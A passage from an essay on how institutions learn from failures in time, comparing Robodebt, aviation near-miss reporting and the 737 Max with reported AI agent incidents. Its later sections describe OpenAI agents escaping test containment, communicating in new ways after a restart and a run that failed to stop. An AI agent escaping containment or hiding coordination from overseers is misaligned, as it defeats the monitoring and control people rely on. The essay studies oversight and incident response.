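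| May 2020 | It announces refunds covering 470,000 debts | How quickly people get their money |
| June 2021 | The Federal Court approves a settlement with A$112 million in compensation | Changes to later schemes |

When the court approved the settlement, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In September 2025, more than ten years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

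The first warning came before the first debt, so it was possible to learn from it before anyone was harmed. The complaints and tribunal decisions that followed were the kind of feedback the institutional view relies on. But tribunal decisions at that level were binding only in the case being decided, and the tribunal didn't publish them. The government could lose a case, cancel that person's debt and continue the scheme. For years, individuals could get redress, but the people running the scheme learned nothing from it.

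The scheme raised an average of about 9,000 debts a month over its 52 months, though the rate varied a lot. Each month's delay after March 2017 therefore affected thousands of people who had not yet received a notice. The government acted within two months of recognising the problem in September 2019. It could evidently stop the scheme quickly once it accepted that it had to, which makes the earlier delay harder to excuse.

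Other governments could also read the inquiry's report. Two years after it came out, HMRC began the full rollout of its Child Benefit suspensions. The errors were different, but both schemes required people who depended on the money to disprove a computer's inference.

### Aviation and the near miss

Aviation offers much better evidence that institutions can learn in time. Its best-known reporting system began with a failure to pass on a lesson. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an approach clearance near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's, as Reynard, Billings and colleagues recount in *The Development of the NASA Aviation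 Safety Reporting System* (1986).

United had learned the lesson within weeks, soon enough for its own pilots. But the lesson never reached the crew of TWA's next flight on the same approach, so it couldn't inform their decisions.

The reporting system started in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. This gives people a reason to describe mistakes that nobody else may have noticed, but deliberate wrongdoing can still be punished.

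Near misses are close to ideal for learning because they provide most of the information an accident would, without the deaths. Airlines also fly the same routes many times in the same types of aircraft, so a lesson from one flight can usually be applied to later ones. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of US airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators, reports that the risk of death in US commercial flying fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Near-miss reporting contributed, but so did better warning equipment, training and aircraft, and the figure doesn't separate their effects.

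The same industry can fail to learn in time. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA quickly sent airlines instructions for pilots, while Boeing worked on the software. A US House committee's investigation later revealed that an FAA analysis from that December had estimated the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The FAA had a clear signal, a capable investigation and the authority to ground the aircraft, but it let the 737 Max keep flying while it waited for the repair. A second one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first and before the repair was finished, killing 157 people.

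### What learning in time requires

In these cases, people usually had some evidence early on, but lacked something else they needed to act on it. OpenAI, for example, had a record of its agents' messages from 12 May but needed somebody to read it and recognise its importance. Public accounts of AI agents suggest that this problem is common. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 papers, technical documents and similar sources. Of these, 37 clearly showed records for monitoring an agent, two clearly showed a way to recover from its actions, and one clearly showed a way for affected people to challenge those actions. The sample leans towards sources with plenty of technical detail, and developers may have safeguards they don't describe. Still, there is more evidence that agents' actions are recorded than that anyone can use the records to put things right.

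Once people recognise a problem, they have to be willing to report it. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, tells Buie-Moltz that the worst result would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities because they fear automatic punishment or shutdowns. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced a bill to give federal officials emergency power to intervene in powerful AI systems. Companies deciding whether to disclose their next failure will have noticed. But Robodebt shows that candour inside an organisation doesn't help if its leaders can ignore it without consequences. In aviation, people who report honest mistakes are protected, but the regulator can still act on the hazard. That compromise seems better than either protecting companies altogether or punishing every disclosure.

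Sharing reports beyond the organisation matters most when failures are rare. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the OpenAI incident by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Anthropic's search, which began with someone else's disclosure, supports this. The law may not guarantee such disclosures. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the OpenAI incident was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be.

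Someone also needs the authority to act on what the organisation has learned. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend the practice behind the "andon cord" in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the line without being punished. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff had a similar option but advised against using it, so organisations need to protect people who stop things and also make clear that they are expected to do so. Rosenbacke and colleagues also treat a stop that nobody has used or tested as unproven, and the run that failed to stop in September illustrates why.

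Even a prompt and well-organised response helps only if the next case resembles the last. AI differs most from aviation in this respect. The mountain in Virginia was still in the same place after pilots had learned where it was, but OpenAI's agents found a new way to communicate within a day of the restart. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says it is an open question whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. Models also change every few months, so a lesson about one may not apply to its successor.

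General lessons may last longer than specific ones. Closing one route out of a test environment protects only against that route, whereas removing impossible tasks, or training agents to stop and say that a task can't be done, could reduce their reason to look for any route. In a brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the UN panel found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response at once. It concluded that developers need several layers of safeguards, so that one unfamiliar trick isn't enough to get past them.

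The remaining requirement is time, and organisations can have less of it when AI makes decisions faster than they can examine them. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* proposes the concept of "accountability elasticity", which is how much an institution's capacity to explain, stop and correct decisions grows when its use of AI grows. Suppose the benefits office goes from 1,000 suspensions a month to 10,000, an increase of 900%, and doubles its reviewers, an increase of 100%. Its elasticity is 100/900, or about 0.11. If the office uses the same faulty rule and still takes three months to learn of the fault, 1,500 people lose their payments instead of 150.

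A pattern of errors does show up sooner at that volume. If the office found the fault in one month, the fault would harm 500 people instead of 1,500, which is still more than three times the original number. Fewer people would be harmed than originally only if the time needed to find the fault shrank by a larger factor than the number of decisions grew.

### Evidence that failures have become rarer

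An organisation that changes its rules after a failure has responded to it, but to show that it gained control over later decisions, it needs evidence that the failure now happens less often than it would have under the old rules.

Counting incidents isn't enough, because the count also depends on how hard people look. OpenAI found more cases of agents escaping containment as it widened its investigation, according to *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*, a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat. The rise shows that the search improved, but not whether agents were escaping more often. Aviation's voluntary reports have the same limitation, since a hundred reports of a hazard may reflect a hundred events or a widely discussed newsletter that prompted people to report it.

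Rare failures also need large samples. Anthropic's four incidents in about 141,000 transcripts amount to one in roughly 35,000. If incidents are independent and their true rate is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* later runs is about

*e*^(−*rn*)

Suppose Anthropic fixes the problem and then finds no incident in 35,000 new runs. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would be a 37% chance of that result. It would take about 106,000 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%. If the fix had halved the rate, there would still be a 78% chance of at least one incident in that many runs, so a real improvement could easily look like a failure. The calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because agents that share discoveries, as OpenAI's did, produce incidents in clusters.

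A laboratory could learn more by studying events that lead up to serious ones and happen more often, such as attempts to get around a network restriction. It could apply a new safeguard to a random half of its test runs, use the same detector on both halves, and compare attempts per thousand runs. It should then repeat the comparison with new tasks and with models that don't remark on being tested. For alerts, it could record the time from the first sign to recognition and from recognition to the stop. OpenAI's 22 days and two and a half hours are two such measurements, but they come from incidents of very different severity. A dozen measurements would give much better evidence of whether its responses are reliably faster.

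Public offices have an easier task, because they make many decisions and can check a random sample without waiting for complaints. A check of 300 suspensions would find about 15 wrongful ones if the error rate were 5%, and about three if it were 1%. Unlike a count of appeals, the sample would include people who didn't know they could object. Checking a sample of Robodebt notices against payslips in 2015 could have exposed the fault in averaging before most recipients had heard of the scheme.
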